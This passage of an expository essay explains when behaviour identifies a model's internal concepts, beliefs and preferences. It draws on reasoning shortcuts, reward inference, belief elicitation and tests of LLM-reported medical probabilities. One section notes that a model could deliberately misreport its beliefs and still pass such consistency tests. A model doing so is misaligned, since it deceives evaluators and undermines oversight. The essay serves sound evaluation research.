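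The one-digit example with two tasks shows why extremality is enough. Suppose the network divides the digit 0 between "zero" and "two". To fit perfectly, it must give the correct labels with certainty, so by extremality both values must lead to the labels for 0. The digits 1 and 2 have other labels, so both would have to use the remaining value, "one". But their labels also differ from each other, so the network would get at least one of the two digits wrong.

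Extremality holds for networks that compute label probabilities by averaging a table of rules over the possible concept values. It may fail for an ordinary concept bottleneck network, whose rule is a layer of adjustable weights. The paper proves that such a network satisfies extremality if, for each concept value, the weight on one label is sufficiently larger than the weights on the other labels.

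The theorem also assumes that the network's concept layer has the same possible values as the true concepts. This excludes solutions that append information the rule ignores, like those in the previous section. Anyone applying the theorem to a network with spare capacity in its concept layer would need another argument to exclude them.

### How the counts grow

Bortolotti and colleagues also count shortcuts for the two-digit task when the network processes each digit separately. They report 64 when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the network learns it. They describe the digits as 0 to 4, but the figures match the four digits 0 to 3. With the true rule, a concept map fits if it preserves the parity of every digit or reverses the parity of every digit. There are 2⁴ = 16 maps of each kind, or 32 in total. The network can also report the two digits in either order, which doubles the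 count to 64, including the intended map. Assuming digits 0 to 3, their fuller results are as follows, with the larger numbers approximate.

| Possible digits | Shortcuts, rule fixed | Shortcuts, rule learned | Rule learned, ignoring what it does with unused values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 384 | 12 |
| 4 | 63 | 111,000 | 127 |
| 5 | 370 | 116 million | 1,400 |
| 8 | 262,000 | 5 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 million |

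Most of the gap between the middle columns comes from parts of the rule that training never uses. With four digits, the rule needs an entry for each of 16 pairs of concept values. If the concept map uses only two values, the labels constrain four of those entries and leave the other 12 free, so 2¹² = 4,096 rules fit the same map. These rules behave identically until something makes the network use the other values, such as a new kind of input or a repair to the concept map. For the concepts the network uses now, the relevant figures are in the last column, where learning the rule roughly doubles the number of shortcuts for four digits and multiplies it by 16 for eight.

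These numbers don't measure how likely a network is to learn a shortcut. Training might avoid shortcuts even when a million exist, or lead to one even when it is the only one, so the authors also trained networks to see whether they learned any.

### What trained networks learned

The experiments use MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and Clevr, a collection of computer-drawn scenes of simple objects. In MNIST-Add, the label is the sum of two digits. This task has no shortcuts if the network processes the digits separately. If it merged 3 and 5, for example, it would have to give 3 + 3 and 5 + 3 the same answer. In MNIST-SumParity, the label indicates only whether the sum is odd, and merging 3 with 5 never changes that. In Clevr, the network sorts scenes into three classes using rules such as "contains a large cube and a large cylinder".

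The networks received only labels, so their concepts had no names. The authors matched each learned concept value to the true value it correlated with best, then scored the concepts. To score a learned rule, they used the same matching to translate the true concepts into learned ones and fed those to the rule. The table gives average F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, for the three kinds of network that they trained on all three tasks.

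| Task | Network | Labels | Concepts | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Add | DeepProbLog, with the true rule supplied | 0.98 | 0.99 | supplied |
| MNIST-Add | Concept bottleneck network | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-Add | Learned truth table | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| MNIST-SumParity | DeepProbLog, with the true rule supplied | 0.99 | 0.43 | supplied |
| MNIST-SumParity | Concept bottleneck network | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
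| MNIST-SumParity | Learned truth table | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Clevr | DeepProbLog, with the true rule supplied | 0.99 | 0.25 | supplied |
| Clevr | Concept bottleneck network | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Clevr | Learned truth table | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

On MNIST-Add, models that predicted the labels well also learned good concepts. This did not hold on the other tasks, even when the models were given the true rule. The truth-table network on MNIST-SumParity used only about two of its ten possible digit values, the smallest number that can fit the labels. The authors attribute this to *simplicity bias*, a tendency of training to find the simplest solution available. Training in these experiments often selected a shortcut much simpler than the intended solution, so an analyst cannot assume that training will find the intended solution just because it seems more natural.

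Even without shortcuts, a network can learn poor concepts in practice. The concept bottleneck network was trained with a small extra term that favours spreading its probabilities over more concept values. Without that term, its label score on MNIST-Add stayed at 0.98, but its concept score fell to 0.74 and its rule score to 0.37. The theorem applies to networks that fit perfectly and satisfy extremality, and a network that predicts labels almost perfectly may do neither.

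The paper reports the same pattern in BDD-OIA, a collection of real driving scenes with 21 concepts, such as the presence of a red light. The concept scores were 0.43 and 0.44, but the label scores were only 0.62 and 0.69. A network that gets so many labels wrong is not using a joint reasoning shortcut as the paper defines it, so this result provides little evidence about how often shortcuts occur on real images.

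### Restrictions and what they fix

A developer can try to remove shortcuts by adding data or limiting the architecture. Both remedies restrict the admissible pairs, but in different ways, as the one-digit task shows.

| Restriction | What it fixes | What it leaves free | Pairs left | Shortcuts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-or-even labels only | That 1 is kept apart from 0 and 2 | Whether 0 and 2 are kept apart | 18 | 12 |
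| Correct labels for every concept value (rule labels) | The rule | Which even value 0 and 2 each receive | 4 | 3 |
| Concept labels for 0 and 1 | The map for those digits | Whether 2 is merged with 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Concept labels for 0 and 2 | The map, and through it the rule | Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| A second task, "is it 0?" | The map and both rules, up to relabelling | The names | 6 | 0 |
| Separate processing of objects | Nothing here, as there is only one object | As with odd-or-even labels only | 18 | 12 |

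*Concept labels* identify the digit in each input. They are most useful for concepts that the task labels do not separate, which is why labelling 0 and 2 works better than labelling 0 and 1. Even a full set of concept labels may leave the rule undetermined. For example, if every training scene with a pedestrian also contains a zebra crossing, the rule can depend on either.

*Rule labels* fix the rule instead. The developer feeds true concepts straight into the rule and trains it to give the right answer. The concept map can still learn any shortcut that exists under the correct rule, such as the car's confusion of pedestrians with red lights.

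Bortolotti and colleagues tested both remedies on the biased training set described earlier, in which an even digit never precedes an odd one. They then tested the concept bottleneck network on the pairs missing from that set.

| Concept labels | Rule labels | Label score on familiar kinds of pair | Label score on missing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| None | All | 0.99 | 0.01 |
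| All | None | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| All | All | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Concept labels alone did not constrain the rule on the missing pairs, and it got most of them wrong. Only the combination worked, and even then the rule's own score on those pairs averaged 0.69 and varied widely between runs.

The failure with rule labels alone is more surprising. To fit the odd–even training pairs under the true rule, the concept map must give all the odd digits values of one parity and all the even digits values of the other. The values assigned to an even digit followed by an odd one would then also have an odd sum, so the labels would be right even if the digits were wrong. The score of 0.01 means that the network did not apply the true rule to definite digit values on the missing pairs. Perhaps either the rule labels did not cover those pairs, or the network relied on the probabilities in its concept layer, while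 rule labels train it only on definite values.

*Several tasks* restrict the concept map without concept labels. The car's emergency rule is an example. A network that learned both driving tasks could not treat pedestrians as red lights, because the tasks require different actions for the two. This remedy works only if every task uses the same concept map. If the one-digit network used separate maps for "is it odd?" and "is it 0?", the second task would not restrict the first map, and all 12 shortcuts would remain. An architecture with a single concept layer guarantees a shared map, but it may still be difficult to find enough tasks that use the same concepts and separate all of them.

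*Separate processing* applies the same concept map to each object in turn. In MNIST-Add, a network that processed both digits together could label 1 and 3 as 2 and 2, which also add up to 4. A network that processes each digit separately cannot do this, because it has no access to the other digit. All the paper's experiments used this restriction, so the poor concepts on MNIST-SumParity and Clevr arose despite it.

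Developers can also train a network to reconstruct its input from its concepts, which should prevent it from merging digits that look different. In the one-digit task, this would remove every shortcut. In the MNIST-SumParity experiments, however, it improved neither the concepts nor the rule. The network passes handwriting style to the reconstruction through separate variables, and the guarantee holds only if those variables can't also carry information about the digit. If they can, the concept layer can still merge digits. *Contrastive learning*, which trains the network to give altered copies of an image the same concepts and different images different ones, reduced merging but didn't make the concepts match the intended ones any better. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* concludes that finding an effective remedy without expensive labelling is still an open problem.

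### Comparing classes of inputs

Another approach uses variation in the inputs themselves. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) examines when differences between classes of observations reveal the hidden concepts that generated the observations. It doesn't assume that the concepts follow a particular distribution or combine in a particular way, such as by addition.

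In one example, sharks have the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles have "shell" and "ocean". Comparing the two classes separates whatever is unique to each from everything else, so an estimated concept corresponding to "shell" will not vary with "ocean" or with anything specific to sharks. The comparison doesn't separate "predator" from "sleek body", since sharks have both and turtles have neither. A third class of sleek-bodied animals that aren't predators would separate them. With enough variety among the classes, such comparisons identify all the concepts that depend on class, up to their order and a separate recoding of each. This remaining ambiguity is essentially the relabelling that the intended semantics allows.

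If the classes are varied enough to separate only some of the concepts, the result still holds for those. An analyst can therefore defend a claim about "shell" even if the classes don't separate "predator" from "sleek body". Concepts that don't vary with class, such as lighting, need a further assumption about how they affect the observations.

The assumptions are still substantial. The concepts must be independent of one another within each class, the observation must preserve all the information in the concepts, and the estimated model must use no more links between classes and concepts than the true one does. The samples must also vary enough to reveal those links. Independence within a class will often be doubtful. Among sharks, for example, a sleeker body may well go with more hunting.

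Another difference is that Zheng and colleagues compare models that reproduce the whole distribution of inputs in each class, whereas Bortolotti and colleagues compare models that reproduce only the labels. A model that has to generate realistic images of both 0 and 2 must keep the difference between them, which a parity classifier can discard. A proof that the data identify a concept therefore shows that someone who fits the right kind of model to the data can recover the concept, and could then use it to check a particular classifier. It doesn't show that the classifier uses the concept.

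### Models without a declared concept layer

A language model has no layer set aside for concepts, and no agreed list of the values such a layer could take. To apply the counting argument, someone would have to choose where the concept map ends, list the possible concepts, and show that the rest of the network receives only those concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues leave extending the argument to language models for future work. They point to a concurrent paper on interpreting language models by Navita Goyal and colleagues, which shows that labels can identify the intended concepts in one kind of concept bottleneck network if training also favours sparse solutions.

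The negative results carry over to models without a concept layer more easily than the theorem does. Removing the concept-layer requirement only adds admissible structures, so any shortcut that fitted the labels before still fits them. Language models learn from much richer data than odd-or-even labels, since predicting text amounts to performing many tasks at once. A model that writes correctly about both 0 and 2 must distinguish them somewhere, but it need not use that distinction in every decision.

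Suppose a developer trains a language model to refuse requests for help with making poisons or explosives, and an evaluator claims that it refuses the poison requests because it recognises poison. The refusals fit that claim, but they would also fit if the model had only a single concept of "dangerous chemistry". The evaluator could also ask the model to sort the requests by type. If the model were a network that used the same single concept layer for both tasks, perfect sorting would rule out the single-concept explanation. But a language model may sort the requests using information that plays no part in its refusals, so the evaluator also needs evidence that the two tasks share their concepts.

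## Separating beliefs from preferences with exclusion restrictions

When a language model makes decisions under uncertainty, an analyst can treat its probability estimate as the concept and how it weighs the downsides of each choice as the rule, even though the model has no declared concept layer.

### One threshold, two explanations

Take a model that decides whether to treat patients, and let p be the probability it assigns to a patient being ill. Treating a healthy patient is a false positive and costs c_FP. Failing to treat an ill patient is a false negative and costs c_FN. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of treating is then (1 − p) × c_FP, and the expected cost of not treating is p × c_FN. Treating is better when

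p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

Suppose an evaluator knows each patient's true probability of illness and finds that the model starts treating at 0.2. One explanation is that the model is *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities match the true ones, and treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm. Another is that it weighs the two mistakes equally but exaggerates the risk, multiplying the true odds by four. A true probability of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4, which the model would turn into 1 to 1, or a probability of 0.5, exactly the threshold for treating when both mistakes are equally bad.

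| True probability | Calibrated agent believes (threshold 0.2) | Exaggerating agent believes (threshold 0.5) | What both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.31 | Don't treat |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Indifferent |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.63 | Treat |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | Treat |

The two agents agree on every patient. Let k be the factor by which an agent multiplies the true odds, and let m be how many times worse it considers a miss than a false alarm. The agent treats when the true odds exceed 1/(km). The evaluator has learned that km = 4, but any positive k fits the data if m = 4/k.

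As with the silent medical agents, the right remedy depends on which explanation is true.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Both of those agents choose sensibly given their beliefs and costs. Without that assumption, the ambiguity is much worse. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann prove that any reward is compatible with any *policy*, a rule for what to do in every situation. Their one-line proof uses a planner (the part of the agent that turns the reward into a policy) that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy.

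Scientists usually deal with such absurd rivals by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Anyone who has a planner and a reward that fit the policy can obtain the policy by running one on the other, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But three absurd pairs need little more than the policy:

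| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows the observed policy | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent actually does, 0 otherwise |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent actually does, 0 otherwise |

These pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation. Simplicity also fails to distinguish an agent from its opposite. Reversing the sign of the reward, and having the planner reverse it again before acting on it, leaves the policy unchanged and makes the program only slightly longer. An agent that wants its patients to recover and treats them well is about as simple as one that wants them to die but consistently chooses treatments that help them.

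The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true pair can be written as a single character. The result therefore applies only to languages in which the constructions above are short. This is a mild condition, since the constructions involve little more than changing a sign or picking the largest number in a list.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would consider reasonable is usually *more* complex than the absurd ones. A description of human planning would have to specify how strongly each bias operates, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part is a conjecture about humans. It may not hold for an artificial agent with a short goal and a short search procedure, but even then the reasonable explanation would only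 tie with its rivals in complexity.

The paper assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation can't help. What can help is an assumption about the planner or the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people must share some assumptions of this kind, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. The treatment example relied on one, namely that the agent minimises expected cost. It excludes the absurd planners but still leaves k and m undetermined. (Classes of equivalent reward functions can remain even when the planner is known exactly.)

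### When the outcome changes what money is worth

Economists often measure beliefs by offering bets. Someone who would pay up to $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains seems to think the chance of rain is 30%. This inference assumes that money is worth the same to them whether or not it rains.

*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives an example in which that assumption fails. A man is paralysed by a neurological illness, and his wife thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. She values money far more if he recovers, because they can enjoy it together. She is willing to pay at most $10,000 for an insurance policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. That price fits her 10% belief if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers as when he doesn't. An analyst who assumed that money was worth the same to her in both cases would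 conclude that she thought his chance of recovery was 90%.

This is the problem of *state-dependent utility*, where a state is one of the ways the world could turn out. If μ(s) is a person's belief in state s and u_s is their utility in that state, expected utility adds up the products μ(s) × u_s. An analyst can replace μ with any other belief μ̃ that gives every state a positive probability, provided that the utilities change to match:

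ũ_s = (μ(s) / μ̃(s)) × u_s

Every product stays the same, so the person makes the same choices. The two treatment agents differ in a similar way. One has the factor of four in its loss from missing an ill patient, and the other has it in its odds that the patient is ill.

Paying the wife for an accurate probability doesn't solve the problem. Under a standard *scoring rule*, which reduces the payment by the squared error of the report, she would do best by reporting 90%. She would get less money if he stays paralysed but more if he recovers, when money is worth more to her. An evaluator who tells a language model that its probabilities will be scored for accuracy also assumes that the value the model places on a good score doesn't depend on the outcome.

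Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, admitted in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Some theorists have argued that the problem doesn't matter, because every fitting pair of beliefs and utilities predicts the same choices between bets. Tsakas replies that people often want beliefs for other purposes. The husband's employer, for instance, might want to know his chance of recovery before extending his contract.

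### Adding something the agent doesn't care about

*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) proposes a solution based on an exclusion restriction. Suppose the husband enters a trial in which he is equally likely to get a new drug or a placebo. His wife knows these chances but not which one he got. She cares whether he recovers, but for a given outcome, she doesn't care which treatment he had.

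The analyst can therefore offer her bets on whether he had the drug or the placebo, some that pay out only if he recovers and others only if he doesn't. Within each kind of bet, money is worth the same to her whichever treatment he had, so her choices reveal her beliefs.

Say she thinks his chance of recovery is 10% with the placebo and 30% with the drug, which averages to 20%. Her bets will show that she puts the chance that he had the placebo at 25% if he recovers and at 56.25% if he doesn't. The analyst doesn't know her overall chance of recovery, r, but the two answers must average to the known 50%:

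0.25r + 0.5625(1 − r) = 0.5

This gives r = 0.2. Her chance of recovery given the placebo is then 0.25 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.1, which is the belief the analyst wanted to find.

Tsakas compares this method to instrumental variables. The method replaces an implausible assumption, that money is worth the same to the wife whether or not her husband recovers, with a more plausible one about the trial. The new assumption would fail if the drug had side effects she cared about. The trial must also be relevant. If she thought the drug did nothing, both her answers would be 50%, and the equation would hold for every r.

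### What a restriction on costs can establish

An exclusion restriction can also help with the treatment agents. Suppose a model starts treating smokers when their true probability of illness reaches 0.2, but non-smokers only when it reaches 0.5. The true odds at these thresholds are 1 to 4 and 1 to 1, so km is 4 for smokers and 1 for non-smokers.

With no restriction on costs, the model could be calibrated for both groups and assign a higher cost to missing an illness in a smoker. If the analyst assumes that smoking affects the model's beliefs but not its costs, m must be the same for both groups and k must be four times as large for smokers, so the model can't be calibrated for both. It may exaggerate the risk to smokers, underestimate the risk to non-smokers, or both. The restriction identifies the relative distortion but not the level of either belief.

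### Testing the probabilities a model reports

Yamin and colleagues use a broader restriction to test whether the probabilities a language model reports could be the beliefs behind its decisions. They assume that the model's utility depends on its action and the patient's true condition, and on nothing else in the case description. Without this restriction, any pattern of decisions would be consistent with the reported probabilities, because the model's utility could favour treating exactly the patients it treats.

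They don't assume that the analyst knows the model's costs, or that the model always picks the best action. The model may choose somewhat randomly, as long as its choice probabilities maximise expected utility minus a penalty that depends only on those probabilities. This condition covers many standard models of noisy choice. They then derive two tests.

The first is *conditional independence*. Given the model's belief, its action should provide no further information about the patient's true condition, because the case description can affect the action only through the belief. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of illness for each of 200 patients and treats half of them. If 40 of the 100 treated patients are ill but only 20 of the 100 untreated ones are, the model's decisions contain information that its reports leave out.

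The second test is *monotonicity*. As the reported probability of illness rises, the model should shift towards actions that are worth relatively more when the patient is ill. Let d_a be the value of action a if the patient is ill minus its value if the patient is healthy, and let q_a(p) be the chance that the model takes action a after reporting p. Then the sum

Σ q_a(p) × d_a

must not fall as p rises. The analyst doesn't know the values d_a, so the test looks for any set of values that makes the sum rise from each group of reports to the next. If none does, no utility function can reconcile the reports with the decisions.

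Yamin and colleagues prove that these two conditions are all that such data can test. If both hold, some approximately rational agent with the reported beliefs would produce the same data. (This direction of the proof needs a slightly weaker condition on the penalty.)

### Results in four medical settings

The tests covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The first two tasks used real patient data, and the other two used probability models built by a pediatric specialist. For each task, the researchers sampled 200 cases and queried each model five times per case. They asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations so that neither answer could influence the other. For the decision, the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

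They tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. These models were all released in 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones. To measure how much information the reports left out, they predicted each patient's condition first from the report alone and then from the report and the decision together. The table shows averages over the four tasks.

| Model | Reduction in prediction error from adding the decision | Monotonicity margin (negative = violation) | Variation when repeating the same prompt | Change in report when the prompt mentions scoring |
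|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 | 0.089 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 | 0.110 | 0.108 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 | 0.097 | 0.218 |

A statistical test rejected conditional independence in all 16 combinations of model and task, but adding the decision clearly improved predictions in only eight. These included all four heart disease combinations, where the average improvement was 16.3%. For DeepSeek R1 on crying infants, adding the decision made predictions slightly worse. The intervals around the models' average improvements are wide (−4.8% to 15.1% for DeepSeek R1), so the data don't establish a ranking of the top three models.

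Noise may account for part of the failure. A model's reports varied by roughly 0.1 when the researchers repeated the same question. If a model has a stable belief but reports it imprecisely, a decision based on that belief will contain information about it that a single report lacks. A failed test therefore shows that the report is an incomplete summary of what drives the decision, which can happen without the model concealing anything.

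The monotonicity results were better. The margin was clearly positive in nine combinations and compatible with zero in six, including all four for diabetes. The only clear violation was Llama 4 Scout on fever, with a small margin of −0.011 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Llama 4 Scout's reports also changed a lot when the prompt said they would be scored by squared error. For the other models, this change was about as large as the ordinary variation between repeated answers.

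In a separate check, the models' probabilities were often inconsistent with each other. For example, the probability of diabetes should equal the average of the probabilities for people who exercise and people who don't, weighted by how likely the patient is to be in each group. The models usually violated rules like this by much more than a simple statistical model did. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well here, so a probability can guide a model's decisions without being consistent with its other probabilities.

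### What passing does not prove

An agent that reports random numbers and acts at random passes the independence test, because its actions contain no information about the patient's condition. An agent also passes if it reports the true probability given the case description, whatever it bases its actions on. Once the analyst knows that probability, nothing else in the description helps predict the patient's condition, so an action based on the description doesn't help either.

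Even passing both tests doesn't determine the level of the belief. If we recode reports that pass, changing the numbers but keeping their order, the new reports divide the patients into the same groups, so independence still holds. Monotonicity also still holds for a condition that is either present or absent, because it then depends only on the order of the reports.

The exaggerating agent from the start of this section can therefore pass in two ways. It can honestly report 0.5 for a patient whose true probability is 0.2, or it can report 0.2 while acting on a belief of 0.5. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass. They describe a pass as closer to failing to refute the report than to proving it.

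Failing the independence test is more informative, but what it shows also depends on the exclusion restriction. Suppose a model believes, and honestly reports, that age has no effect on the risk of some disease, but treats older patients more readily because it thinks a missed diagnosis would harm them more. If older patients are ill more often, the model's decisions will predict illness better than its reports do, and it will fail the test. Yamin and colleagues would count the effect of age as part of the model's belief, on the grounds that no observation of this kind could distinguish it from a preference. That convention is reasonable for deciding whether a report contains all the predictive information in a decision, but poor for deciding whether the model was honest.

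Identifying the level requires other information, such as the model's beliefs about the costs. An evaluator might try to supply this by changing the costs stated in the prompt.

### Judges who make prediction mistakes

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) studies a similar problem in people. Judges in New York City decide whether to release defendants awaiting trial, based on the risk that they won't appear in court. The judges don't report probabilities, and they may notice things in the courtroom that the records leave out. The researcher never learns whether a detained defendant would have appeared.

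The threshold has the same form as before. Detaining someone who would have appeared is a false positive, and releasing someone who doesn't appear is a false negative. Rambachan allows some characteristics, such as a defendant's race, to affect how a judge weighs these mistakes. Others, such as a history of missing court dates, may affect only the judge's beliefs. A judge must then apply a single threshold, t, to all defendants who are alike in the first set of characteristics.

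If the judge's beliefs are accurate, everyone they release should have a risk of at most t given what the judge knows, and everyone they detain a risk of at least t. This must also hold on average for each group of defendants with the same recorded characteristics:

highest failure rate in any released group ≤ t ≤ lowest failure rate in any detained group

The failure rates on the right are unknown, so Rambachan replaces each with the highest value that the data allow. He can calculate these limits because New York assigns judges to cases more or less at random. Defendants released by lenient judges therefore provide evidence about how similar defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

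For example, if the highest failure-to-appear rate among a judge's released groups is 15% and the lowest upper limit on that rate among the detained groups is 25%, the threshold lies between 15% and 25%. A judge with accurate beliefs must then consider a wrongful release between 3 and 5.7 times as bad as a wrongful detention. But if one of the released groups fails to appear 40% of the time, no threshold fits, because the judge is releasing people who are riskier than others they detain. No allowed combination of preferences and private information can explain that if the judge's beliefs are accurate.

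Rambachan proves that this test needs both kinds of restriction. If every characteristic can affect the judge's preferences, each group can have its own threshold, and the data will fit as long as they are consistent with the judge having some useful private information. If the missing failure rates could take any value, the judge may have known exactly which defendants wouldn't appear.

Under these restrictions, at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes between 2008 and 2013. Their beliefs about risk varied too little between defendants whose recorded characteristics predicted low risk and those whose characteristics predicted high risk. Rambachan estimates that replacing these judges' decisions with an algorithm only at the extremes of predicted risk would do at least as well as the existing system. Replacing all their decisions could do worse, depending on how society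 weighs detention against missed court dates.

This test detects mistakes that put defendants in the wrong order, but like the tests of reported probabilities, it can't detect an exaggeration that applies equally to everyone. A judge who multiplied every defendant's odds by four would look like an accurate judge with different preferences.

An evaluator could apply the same test to a language model without asking it for probabilities. Testing the model on past cases with known outcomes would avoid the problem of missing data, but records from actual use might lack some outcomes. If the model rejects a loan application, for instance, no one learns whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

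The evaluator would still have to justify the exclusion restriction. Rambachan suggests relying on established practice in the field, using legal or social norms about what should affect the costs, or reporting how the conclusion changes under different restrictions. For an AI system, a norm is often easy to find, such as a hospital's requirement that a missed diagnosis count equally regardless of the patient's income. But the requirement doesn't show that the model follows it, so a failed test could mean either that the model misjudges the risk or that it gives missed diagnoses different weight depending on income.

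### What observed logits add

For models whose weights are public, analysts can also observe *logits*, the scores a model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) before converting them to probabilities. The model chooses option i with probability proportional to exp(u_i / τ), where u_i is the option's logit and τ is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the choices are.

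Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is the formula for a standard economic model of choice, in which people choose the option with the highest utility plus random noise. Economists have to infer the utilities from people's choices, but in a language model the logits take the place of utilities, and an analyst can read them directly.

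Reading the logits directly avoids repeated queries and lets an analyst distinguish a strong preference from a low temperature. Sampled choices reveal only the difference between two logits divided by the temperature, so an analyst who has only those choices and doesn't know the temperature can't make that distinction.

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments with stated average returns and standard deviations, answering with a single token. They assumed that the value of an investment is

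V = μ − βR

where μ is its average return, R is its standard deviation squared plus its average return squared, and β measures aversion to risk. They also assumed that logits rise in proportion to V, by the same factor in every prompt. They used logits for seven open models and sampled choices for five proprietary ones.

All twelve models were averse to risk, with β ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. An investment with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation has an R of 1,000, while one with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation has an R of 125. A model prefers the safer investment if β exceeds 5/875, or about 0.006, so the least and most risk-averse models would make opposite choices.

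These estimates don't separate beliefs from preferences. The logits depend on β multiplied by R, so a model that treated every R as twice its stated value and had half the β would produce the same logits. The experiment assumes that the model's beliefs match the stated figures, which is reasonable when those figures are in the prompt. A medical case description usually doesn't state the probability of illness, so we can't make the same assumption there.

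Logits could distinguish the two treatment agents if they measured expected cost on a fixed scale. If a false alarm costs 1, the calibrated agent's expected saving from treating is 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1, where p is now the true probability of illness. The exaggerating agent's is (5p − 1)/(1 + 3p). Both change sign at p = 0.2, but the curves have different shapes. When the patient is certainly healthy, the saving is −1 for both agents. When the patient is certainly ill, it is 4 for the calibrated agent and 1 for the exaggerating agent. Multiplying the odds doesn't change a probability of 0 or 1, so the savings in these two cases depend only on the agents' costs.

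This comparison works only if logits are proportional to expected utility. Another agent could have the exaggerating agent's beliefs and costs but produce the calibrated agent's logits, by converting expected savings into logits differently. A language model's architecture doesn't guarantee proportionality, so the analyst has to assume it.

Some of Buchanan and Foster's own results raise doubts about a fixed scale. When the two investments were identical, nine of the twelve models strongly favoured one label over the other. The researchers corrected for this by swapping the labels and combining the results. They also added a third option that was clearly worse than the other two. This should not have affected the choice between those two, but it changed their relative odds in every model, sometimes by a lot. The order of the models' preferences was much more reliable. The models always favoured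 an investment with a higher return and lower risk, and their rankings were nearly always consistent across pairs. Logits are therefore better evidence of which option a model prefers than of how strongly it prefers it.

The researchers also fine-tuned a small Llama model to have a chosen level of risk aversion, β. With targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, they recovered values of 0.000087 and 0.00456 on new choices. These are close, but neither target falls within the 95% interval implied by the paper's standard errors. The training pushed the logits towards the values implied by the target β. It could have done this by changing how the model weighs risk or how it interprets the stated figures, and the estimate of β would be the same either way.

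## Changing one part at a time with instruments

An instrument can help distinguish two explanations that fit the same behaviour by changing one part of the structure and leaving the other alone, as rain changed supply without changing demand. For a network, an evaluator needs an input change that affects either the concepts or the decision rule, but not both.

An instrument must affect the part it targets and affect the output only through that part, and the evaluator must assign it independently of everything else that affects the output. For example, the instrument could be a stricter *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a language model receives before a user's request, and the target could be the model's rule for refusing.

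| Condition | How a stricter prompt can fail it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| It has an effect | The model ignores the prompt | See whether refusals change in the task under study |
| Its assignment is independent | Operators who expect harmful requests choose stricter prompts | Try every prompt on the same requests, or assign prompts at random |
| It acts through one part only | The prompt also makes harmless requests seem more dangerous to the model | Measure the part that should stay fixed, and compare several instruments |

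Independent assignment is easier to arrange here than in economics, because an evaluator can give the same model the same request under ten different system prompts, while an economist can't rerun a harvest with different weather. In records of ordinary use, however, system prompts may not be assigned independently of requests. A bank's chatbot and a chemistry tutor have different system prompts but also receive different requests, so comparing their refusal rates reveals little about what the prompts do.

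### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists have used instruments of this kind since the 1950s to separate what people perceive from how they decide. Their framework, *signal detection theory*, grew out of wartime work on radar and sonar (Ashby and Wenger, 2023, *Statistical Decision Theory*). In the basic task, an observer says whether a faint signal is present. When the theory is applied to a model's refusals, a harmful request is the signal and refusing counts as answering "yes".

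On each request, the model has some amount of evidence of harm, X, and refuses if X exceeds a threshold t. The standard version of the theory assumes that X is normally distributed for both harmful and harmless requests, with the same standard deviation. The units are arbitrary, so we can set the standard deviation to 1 and the average for harmless requests to 0. The average for harmful requests is then d′, the model's *sensitivity*.

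Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. Let z(p) be the point on the standard normal curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The *criterion*, c, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the two averages, so a lower c means more refusals.

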